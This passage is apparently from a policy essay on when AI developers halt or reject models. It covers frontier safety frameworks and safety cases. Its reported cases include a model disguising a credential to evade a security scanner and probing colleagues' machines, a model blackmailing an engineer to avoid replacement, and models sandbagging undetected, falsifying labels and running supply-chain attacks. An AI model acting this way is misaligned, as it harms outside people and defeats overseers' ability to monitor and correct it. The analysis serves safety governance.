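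These methods also need a known fault that somebody can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) instead considers alignment research that is hard to check. It argues that even without sabotage by AI researchers, honest mistakes could mislead developers. If people and AI agents overlook the same systematic error, they could become confident that the next model is aligned when it isn't.

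### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's repair of its long-running model shows what developers can learn from past failures. The model had wrongly posted to the programming contest, and in another task it tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential to get past. OpenAI's safeguards had been judging each action separately, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

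OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This is encouraging because forgetting is a specific weakness that developers can measure and correct. But forgetting does not explain the disguised credential, since the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner.

OpenAI tested the repair by recreating a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of these cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had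 permission to stop, and this was harmless partly because the command happened to time out.

This replay mainly tested the new monitoring. The model still attempted misaligned actions, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often it did so before and after the repair. OpenAI had strong evidence that it would catch these failures if they happened again, but weaker evidence that the model had become less inclined to misbehave.

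A single replay can also mislead. OpenAI notes that the model may not try the same thing again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the repair had no effect and the model still misbehaves in 30% of replays of some situation, one replay would have a 70% chance of being clean, while ten replays would have only a 3% chance of all being clean. Repeating each situation deals with the randomness, but it won't reveal a fault that appears only in situations the developer has not yet seen.

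After restoring limited access, OpenAI watched the model for several weeks and saw no serious attempt to get around its safeguards. Real work is better evidence of how the model treats its safeguards than a replay is, provided the monitor caught any attempts. Together, the replay and the weeks of use are a reasonable basis for limited access under monitoring, which is all that OpenAI allowed. They would not be enough for general release, where far more people would use the model for far more varied work.

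### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and that it sometimes kept up a deception when questioned. It could also deliberately underperform to avoid losing abilities or being withdrawn. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, either publicly or internally.

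Anthropic had already noticed much of this. It attributed the problem largely to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that set up a conversation). Most of Apollo's tests used such prompts to tell the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic said that several rounds of changes had largely solved the excessive obedience. One change was to restore a relevant dataset that it had accidentally left out of training.

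When a model is rejected because of an accident like the missing dataset, there should be less reason to worry about the next version. But the missing dataset may not explain everything Apollo saw. An obvious fault can also hide subtler ones, because testers spend their time on what they find first and may blame it for every odd result.

The obvious check was to repeat Apollo's tests on the final model, but Anthropic had no results from doing so. It relied instead on its own work, including an automated tool that put the model through similar scenarios. It believed the final model would behave in Apollo's scenarios roughly as other released models did. Anthropic also had a good deal of other evidence, because its wider assessment continued throughout training and included reviews of real pilot use.

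A commenter in the discussion under *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to pay Apollo for an assessment, receive that advice, and not bring Apollo back for the final tests. The same commenter liked the system card overall and thought other companies behaved far worse. The criticism of the testing is fair, because running the same tests on both versions would have shown how much had changed, and an outside tester has less reason than the developer to hope for a good result. The case against relying on those tests alone is that Anthropic had by then seen what Apollo was looking for, but Apollo could have added new scenarios.

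Anthropic fixed the fault it understood best, but the final model kept some others. In one scenario, it tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced, though Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement. The model also tended to continue an escape that it believed was already under way. Anthropic found that ordinary training had barely discouraged this and added specific measures only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company accepted the risk because it judged its security sufficient for a model of that ability and because the model rarely started such attempts.

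### GPT-6 Astra's conflicting results

GPT-6 Astra followed a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than a cancelled prototype, but OpenAI faced the same question of whether the new model was safer. Most of the results in Astra's system card favour Astra, but one strongly favours Sol. Help Net Security's later report on that test gives a figure for Sol as well.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
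|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, honeypot | A substantial attack on a planted service outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, warnings at work | Trying to get round a barrier after meeting it | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI, replayed staff coding tasks | A flag for serious misaligned behaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research, research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated attack | Completing an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

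After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote the honeypot test using the hardest problems from the cyber evaluation involved. It planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of runs (OpenAI first reported 56%). Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

OpenAI says it built no training environments to target this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result therefore reflects more than training to pass this particular test. But the test covers only two planted services, and it closely resembles an incident that OpenAI had studied in detail.

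The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, started from a different kind of misconduct, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. AISI had seen in July how such behaviour could arise, when agents in one of its own evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two.

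In AISI's new test, the model faced a hard cybersecurity task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and everything on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

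The system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 12% (60 of 499 runs). The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, but even 12% is too high to dismiss as a fluke.

The results can all be accurate, because the tests gave models different opportunities to misbehave. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test infrastructure alone without learning to do the same with outside software. The tests also counted attacks differently. OpenAI counted all attacks on its honeypot, including failed ones, while AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks. A more skilful model would therefore score worse on AISI's measure even if it tried no more often. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

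Unclear instructions also played a large part. When AISI more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number of attacks fell to 2 in 500. Astra also asked permission before acting in 81% of a set of runs more likely to provoke misconduct, which neither older model did. But it sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automatic. This suggests that Astra is inclined to ask permission but too willing to act without it. A user would be safer with Astra than with Sol if somebody were there to answer its requests, but perhaps less safe otherwise.

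The remaining explanation is that Astra suspected it was in a simulation. It often considered this possibility in AISI's test and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulated world. The result would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real. But AISI cautions that models from other companies have taken real unsanctioned actions after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated. Astra's suspicion also makes its good results harder to interpret. It often reasoned about whether the honeypot problems were intentionally impossible, and Apollo found that it voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Because these rates were so high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence either way.

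The simulation of staff coding tasks is probably the best guide to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks and had each model produce the next turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Leaving out cases where either model showed awareness of a test made the difference slightly larger. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A judge that reads a model's reasoning may also miss more misbehaviour if the reasoning reveals less.

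A replacement that behaves better may be no safer to release if it is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, Astra could do so without its monitors detecting it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new method halves the share of unsafe models from 30% to 15% but makes models harder to monitor, so the share of unsafe models detected falls from 90% to 75%. A model that passes then has a 4.4% chance of being unsafe, almost the same as before.

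Six days after launch, OpenAI added to the system card that seeing no failures does not show that a model will be reliable elsewhere. Astra is probably less likely than Sol to cheat in the ways OpenAI already knew about. But neither model is safer in every respect, and a developer that ran only the honeypot test would not have discovered this.

The improvement did not necessarily carry over to later models. OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less honest with users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, about two weeks before AISI published a test of its hacking ability, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in a median of 15.4 hours, compared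 with 42.6 hours for the original Astra. The test shows how much damage GPT-6.2 Astra could do without its safeguards, but not whether OpenAI corrected the faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1.

### Showing that a replacement is not good enough

Critics who warn that a replacement is unsafe are sometimes wrong, and false alarms make up a larger share of warnings as models get safer. With the same tests as before, about 11% of rejections are mistaken if 30% of candidates are unsafe, but just over half are mistaken if only 5% are unsafe. A developer that has improved its method therefore has more reason to question any single failed test, and one that wrongly believes it has improved will question failed tests for the same reason.

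A developer can also object, often correctly, that a bad result is doubtful because the test was artificial. Anthropic raised this objection about Apollo's scenarios, which used invented company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", and AISI raised it about its own simulation. The objection applies equally to good results, so a developer cannot consistently use it to dismiss only the failures.

Comparisons with earlier models are useful, but they can also set too low a standard. OpenAI called Astra better aligned than Sol, and Anthropic judged Opus 4's overall tendency to misbehave comparable to that of its prior models. If each model is allowed to be 10% worse than the last, the rate of misbehaviour could roughly double after seven models, though no single increase would look serious. The standard can also be too low because the previous model behaved badly. And a rate of misbehaviour that was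 tolerable in a weaker model may not be tolerable in one that can break into well-defended networks.

Tests change as well. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September and reran Astra on the new versions. It had also increased the number of types of misalignment it tracks from 6 to 11. Developers have good reason to improve their tests, since old ones become less useful as models improve, but scores from different versions are not comparable. Showing that a replacement is better or worse requires running the old and new models on the same version.

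Often there is no agreed threshold to compare the result with. OpenAI, for example, did not publish the rate of deception that it would have accepted in GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can hardly prove that a replacement exceeds an unstated limit. Even when the limit is stated, test results may not show whether the model meets it. Two attacks in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so if the limit were 0.5%, the developer and its critics could both claim that the result supports them.

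### Who should have to prove it

Inconclusive evidence delays a replacement if the developer has to show that it is safe enough, but not if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

The relative costs of the two possible mistakes suggest who should have the burden of proof. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be L times as costly as needlessly holding back a safe one, and that P is the chance that the model is unsafe. Holding it back is the better choice when

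P × L > 1 − P.

In the first example, where the model has a 4.3% chance of being unsafe, this means holding it back if an unsafe release would be more than about 22 times as bad as a needless delay. The second candidate in the later example has a 19% chance of being unsafe, so a ratio of a little over 4 is enough to justify holding it back. If a model's worst fault is that it tends to give up on hard tasks, an unsafe release may be no worse than a delay. For a model that could attack well-protected systems without help, the ratio is probably far above 22, and passing one imperfect set of tests would not justify release.

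The developer is also in a much better position than its critics to produce the evidence. It has the weights and the training data, and it knows how the earlier model failed and how many versions it tried before one passed. Critics usually have a few days with the model, or only a published summary.

The main objection is that nobody can prove a model safe. By the rule of three, even 3,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, and only for tasks like those tested. Requiring certainty would therefore amount to a permanent ban. Delay can also do harm, especially when the replacement would take over from a worse model. If Astra is safer than Sol in most everyday work, customers were using the more dangerous model for that work every week that OpenAI held Astra back.

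These points support setting a standard that developers can meet and comparing the replacement with whatever people would use instead. They do not justify making critics prove that the replacement is unsafe, particularly after a predecessor has failed, because that failure raises the chance that the next model is unsafe too. A developer could reasonably have to explain the earlier failure, repeat on the final version the tests that revealed it, add tests that it did not use in training, and disclose how many candidate models it tried. It could also set the pass mark before seeing the results, so that it could not adjust the mark to fit the model.

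How much evidence a developer needs can also depend on how widely people will use the model. Evidence too weak to justify a public release can be enough to let a few employees try the replacement under close monitoring, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. If a model has very dangerous abilities, the developer needs strong evidence even for this limited trial.

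## When do companies' own rules require a stop?

Many leading developers have published a frontier safety framework that includes some promise to stop. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form of such a promise. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to build them. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that customers can't easily get this help from it. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about how soon such a model will exist.

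How well the promise works depends on its details. The list of capabilities may omit the danger that arises, the required safeguards may be vague, and an exception may let the developer continue.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets two thresholds in each of three areas of capability. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

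| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
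| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI can keep developing a model at the High level if it protects the model with strong security. For High capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it must also add safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. High self-improvement ability requires only the security controls.

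At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its two signs of Critical self-improvement are a research agent with superhuman ability and a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks would be an example of that pace. A company that waited for the second sign would already have had months of very fast progress before its rule required it to stop.

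OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model has reached either level, but no score triggers a level automatically. An internal advisory group weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. This is sensible when a test is flawed, but it means outsiders can't tell from a score whether the rule applies.

### Does Critical require a halt?

Some press reports correctly say that the framework requires a pause at the Critical level. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development", but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

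The more natural reading of the instruction is that OpenAI must write the safeguard standard and then meet it before it can resume, because elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Read alone, the instruction would let OpenAI resume once it had written the standard, which is much easier than building the safeguards. If OpenAI had written and met the standard before a model reached Critical, it would not have to halt.

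On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it acted before it had proof. That was a cautious way to apply the rule's threshold. A company that waits for proof can continue as long as its test results are ambiguous, as they often are. For instance, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research had a range that included Anthropic's threshold.

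OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Jobs that met the new security requirements could run while the others stayed paused. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including use outside training and evaluations. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later.

The decision may well have complied with the framework, because OpenAI had defined stricter requirements and moved work into environments that met them. But the April 2025 text describes safeguards for the High standard in some detail and leaves the Critical standard for later, so outsiders had no published standard to check the decision against.

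OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced a revision only on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level. According to Axios, OpenAI explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That explanation is a little generous, because the company had thoroughly revised the framework only 16 months earlier. OpenAI has since published several posts about its new practices, but it seems not to have published a complete rewrite by the end of November.

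OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to OpenAI's released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the older document remains more important for prototypes.

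### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

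The argument for the exception is that safeguards achieve less when the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If anyone can get a rival's model to help with an attack, refusing the same help may inconvenience legitimate users and protect few people.

However, several companies could each make this argument. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 5% yearly chance of a disaster, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. No company increases the existing risk by more than a fifth, but together they double it to 10%. Staying more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because a company can meet that condition by being only slightly more protective than the least careful developer in the industry.

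The requirement to announce any change constrains OpenAI. It did not invoke the exception when it explained its August pause. But rivals can also affect its decisions less visibly, because the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. OpenAI does not attach the same three conditions to that judgement.

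### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The pledge was unusual because it covered training as well as release and did not depend on what competitors were doing.

The policy went through several revisions but kept conditions for halting both development and release. These conditions were still in version 2.2, which METR included in its December 2025 comparison. That version paired capability thresholds with "Required Safeguards" meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

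Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It built the new policy around roadmaps for its safety work and public reports on risk. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), presented the change as a response to the consequences of falling behind.

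A reasonable argument supports this condition. If a company without a lead stops, a rival may soon build an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The pause would then delay the danger only briefly, and the more careful company would have less influence over what happens next.

Requiring a pause only when a company has a "significant lead" removes the promise where it mattered most, in a close race. A company with a comfortable lead can pause with little loss and might do so without a rule, but a company in a close race has strong reasons to continue, and a promise made in advance is meant to stop it from acting on them. A significant lead is also hard to measure, especially when companies keep their best models private, and a company judging its own lead has a stake in the result.

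Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments in the summer of 2026 and announced in November that it would delay pretraining its next model, though its rules apparently did not force it to do either. The newsletter Transformer had headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, a prediction that proved wrong. Anthropic's decisions are encouraging about its judgement that year, but employees, investors and the public can't hold it to voluntary pauses the way they could hold it to a pledge.

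In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause because its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reports. That conclusion depended on people following the safeguards in Anthropic's 186-page report. But in incidents the company had disclosed a few weeks earlier, its models reached outside organisations' systems because somebody had accidentally left them with internet access. A rule might have stopped those tests if it had required someone to verify the safeguard before each one, instead of only requiring the safeguard on paper.

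thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested an informal use of Anthropic's lead. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, he thought Anthropic was clearly ahead and could afford to hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November. That does not show that it broke its policy, since the policy requires a pause only when safeguards are inadequate, but it does show how little a lead guarantees by itself.

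### How the five frameworks compare

Twelve companies had published frameworks when METR compared them. Six had conditions for halting both development and release, three for halting only release, two for halting only development, and one for neither. xAI was one of the three with conditions for halting only release.

The table lists the main stop rules of five developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions in METR's comparison, which the companies may have revised since.

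| Framework | What triggers a stop | What it covers | What permits resumption | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical ability without the required safeguards | High: release, and for cybersecurity also large-scale internal use. Critical: development too | Sufficient safeguards; at Critical, OpenAI must first specify a standard | Can lower its requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards |
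| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Inadequate safeguards while Anthropic has a significant lead | Development | Unclear | No pause without a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A "critical capability level" without adequate mitigation | Development and release | Company bodies approve a response plan | Unclear |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | A catastrophic risk that the model would "uniquely" enable and Meta cannot mitigate | Development and release | By implication, successful mitigation | By implication, risks that other tools already create |
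| xAI, as of December 2025 | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Release | Unclear | xAI lists procedures that it "may" use |

Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold, which applies only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. This promise sounds the firmest, but the rule might never apply if a competitor's model already enabled the same attack. The uniqueness condition therefore works somewhat like OpenAI's exception for competition, except that Meta has no duty to announce anything. Meta's rule also requires that the risk "cannot be mitigated", and Meta decides whether it can.

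Google DeepMind's capability levels cover misalignment, harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, while Meta's cover only cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, company bodies review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). These bodies have considerable freedom because the plan could call for a long halt or just for more monitoring.

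xAI's numerical thresholds should make it easier to tell when a rule applies. A number is useful only if the test behind it is sound, though, and a model that recognises the test could stay below the threshold.

### Thresholds or incidents?

Of the seven known stops described earlier, only OpenAI's August pause had a published capability threshold among its stated causes. The other stated cause was the Hugging Face incident, which had already led OpenAI to stop some work before it reached any conclusion about Astra. The threshold seems to have had its clearest effect on the restrictions specific to Astra.

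An escape caused the September pause, and there was no new finding about the model's capabilities. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions, neither of which is a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic described its November delay as a precaution. OpenAI's long-running model, which lost internal access before July, had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations did not cover.

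This record may understate the effect of thresholds. A developer that expects its model to reach one can build the safeguards in time and never need to stop, which is the purpose of the rules. We would then hear about stops only when planning had failed. A threshold may also have influenced some decisions that companies explained only vaguely, such as Meta's delay.

But the incidents reveal a gap in the rules. OpenAI's thresholds concern a model's capabilities, while most of the trouble in 2026 came from how models tended to behave and from weak barriers around them. The Preparedness Framework put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and undermining safeguards in separate "research categories", which have no High or Critical level. Its requirement for safeguards against a misaligned model in cybersecurity applied to large-scale internal deployment. The Hugging Face attack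 began in an evaluation, which is arguably not deployment.

The attack killed nobody, and it was also far too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI rightly did not ignore it, but the company's published rules contained little guidance on how serious a smaller incident had to be before training should stop.

OpenAI has begun to fill this gap. On 18 August it said it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework, with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September, it described a set of alignment tests that Astra had to pass before wider internal use. It also promised to slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". That promise is broad enough to cover the incidents of 2026, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

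### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, while its second pause was still in force, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

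This would reverse the default set by a capability threshold, which lets training continue until somebody finds a dangerous ability.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of OpenAI's guidelines for training, containing and monitoring models. Under these guidelines, developers should check the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the scoring, and hide the model's reasoning from the automatic scorers, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. They should track how often a model recognises a test and set a rate that blocks further progress. They should also use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a system that pauses an affected run automatically.

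According to thezvi, the guidelines also call for staff to imagine that the run has gone wrong and write down their objections in advance, and they require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Developers would have to be able to pause a run and roll it back, describe the remaining risks, and investigate the root cause of any misaligned behaviour.

A short invented example shows how such a case might work for a run in which a model learns to write software.

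| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This run is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company |
| Argument | The model can cause outside harm only by reaching an outside network. The barriers make this unlikely. If it happens anyway, monitors will detect it and the run will stop before serious harm occurs |
| Evidence | The latest checkpoint failed to escape in repeated attempts; monitors caught 95 of 100 simulated escapes; in a drill, the automatic stop worked within a minute |
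| Finding that would defeat it | The model reaches an outside network and the monitors miss it, or the automatic stop fails |

Suppose we estimate from the evidence that the chance of an escape during the run is 2%, and that the chance of monitors missing an escape is 5%. If these chances are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. But a model clever enough to get past the barriers may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors would miss half of such escapes, the chance rises to one in 100. The evidence in the table doesn't settle how many they would miss, because the simulated escapes may have been easier to spot than real ones. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests in which a strong model tries to get past both the barriers and the monitors.

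The last row matters because it commits the developer before the run starts. In OpenAI's September escape, the barriers and the automatic stop both failed, and the run continued for more than two hours. If staff had agreed beforehand that either failure invalidated the safety case, they would have had much less to discuss. After a finding like this, the run should not continue until the developer has repaired the safety case as well as the specific hole the model used.

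By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, alongside its safety reviews before internal use and before release. How demanding each review is depends on the standard OpenAI applies. The company expects different evidence at each stage. During research, when it knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As more people use a model and it gains more access, the argument that it is safe has to rely more on evidence that it is aligned.

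### Criticism of safety cases

Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, objects that OpenAI still treats reinforcement learning as something that must happen and promises only to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should have to guarantee that its training will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and shouldn't train if it can't. thezvi replies that some damage could be acceptable if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but that this no longer holds if the damage has no clear upper limit. Safety cases don't resolve this disagreement, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for outsiders, who usually haven't agreed to any.

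thezvi considers OpenAI's list far better than current practice if the company carries it out fully. He doubts that it would amount to an adequate safety case for a much more intelligent system, partly because a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. He would also count a misaligned attempt as an incident even if a barrier stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This seems right for deciding whether to halt training, since a failed attempt tells the developer about the model as well as the barrier.

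Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), at the University of York, make a more basic criticism of how the AI field uses safety cases. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compares AI researchers' work with practice in industries that have long used safety cases, such as aviation and nuclear power. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. In these industries, engineers start the case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. The AI work concentrates on arguing that a finished model is safe to release.

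An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence for its safety. A developer that trains a model first and then looks for faults has mainly test results to rely on. Passing tests would be weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for an aircraft, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

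Feakins and colleagues think this undermines the usual argument for safety cases in AI, which is that they have worked in other industries. If AI developers leave out the methods that made safety cases work there, that success is little evidence that they will work in AI. The result could be "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. They also find weaknesses in individual arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system creates no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

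The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and who counted design and training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier work briefly discusses a system's whole life, but they want developers to do much more than mention it.

OpenAI's September guidelines, which came six months after the York paper, address part of the criticism by asking for an argument during training. But according to The Indian Express, they cover only RL and leave out internal and external deployment. Pretraining comes before RL, so a developer following only these guidelines would write the argument only after choosing the model's architecture and most of its data. OpenAI's later stage reviews extend the checks to deployment, but splitting the process into stages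 creates a risk that nobody examines how the parts affect one another, which Feakins and colleagues also warn about.

GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, had become both more persistent and more likely to exceed its authority. A reviewer looking only at training might have welcomed the persistence, and one looking only at the product might have tried to fix the model's behaviour with tighter permissions. A reviewer would have had to follow the model from one stage to the next to see that the two changes might be connected.

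## Who inside a company decides, and who can overrule them?

At OpenAI, the staff on call may be the first to decide whether a dangerous run continues. The 30-minute rule for serious alerts lets the safety, security and research teams pause a run themselves, and Help Net Security, in describing the rule, doesn't mention any need to ask an executive first. That suits an emergency, but it leaves a costly decision to people whose colleagues are waiting for the run to finish.

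Staff do not always use this authority. The rule called for a pause after half an hour, but during the September escape they investigated while the run continued, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It covers how staff judge the severity of an incident, which teams they notify and how response teams contain it. The summary that OpenAI published in May 2026 does not name anyone with final authority to stop a run.

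### The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

The Preparedness Framework sets out a slower process for deciding whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It can also consult outside experts, and it has the final say on whether the framework covers an ambiguous case.

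The group has no veto. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, because it does not have what OpenAI calls "the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. A member who recommends a delay may therefore need the person who opposed it to reappoint them.

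An argument for this arrangement is that it makes one person clearly responsible for the decision and prevents a divided panel from delaying it indefinitely. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore leave an internal record, though the public might never see it.

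The framework is less clear about who can halt training. Under it, the group reviews deployments, including important agents used only by staff, and selected checkpoints that might pose a severe risk during development. A training run in which the model behaves badly without approaching a capability threshold doesn't fit easily into either category. It is unclear who ordered the August pause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, explained the pause to the press.

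OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This could allow any one of them to veto a training run, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can't veto a release. But two of the three are also responsible for research progress, and all three may be relying on the same report. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines when it published them.

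OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change the formal arrangements again. In November, the company wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. That wording doesn't specify which decisions the group sees.

### What the committee can do under the 2025 terms

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In an update for the Paris AI summit the following February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes a slightly different arrangement, in which the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the board has the power to reverse a decision or order a different one.

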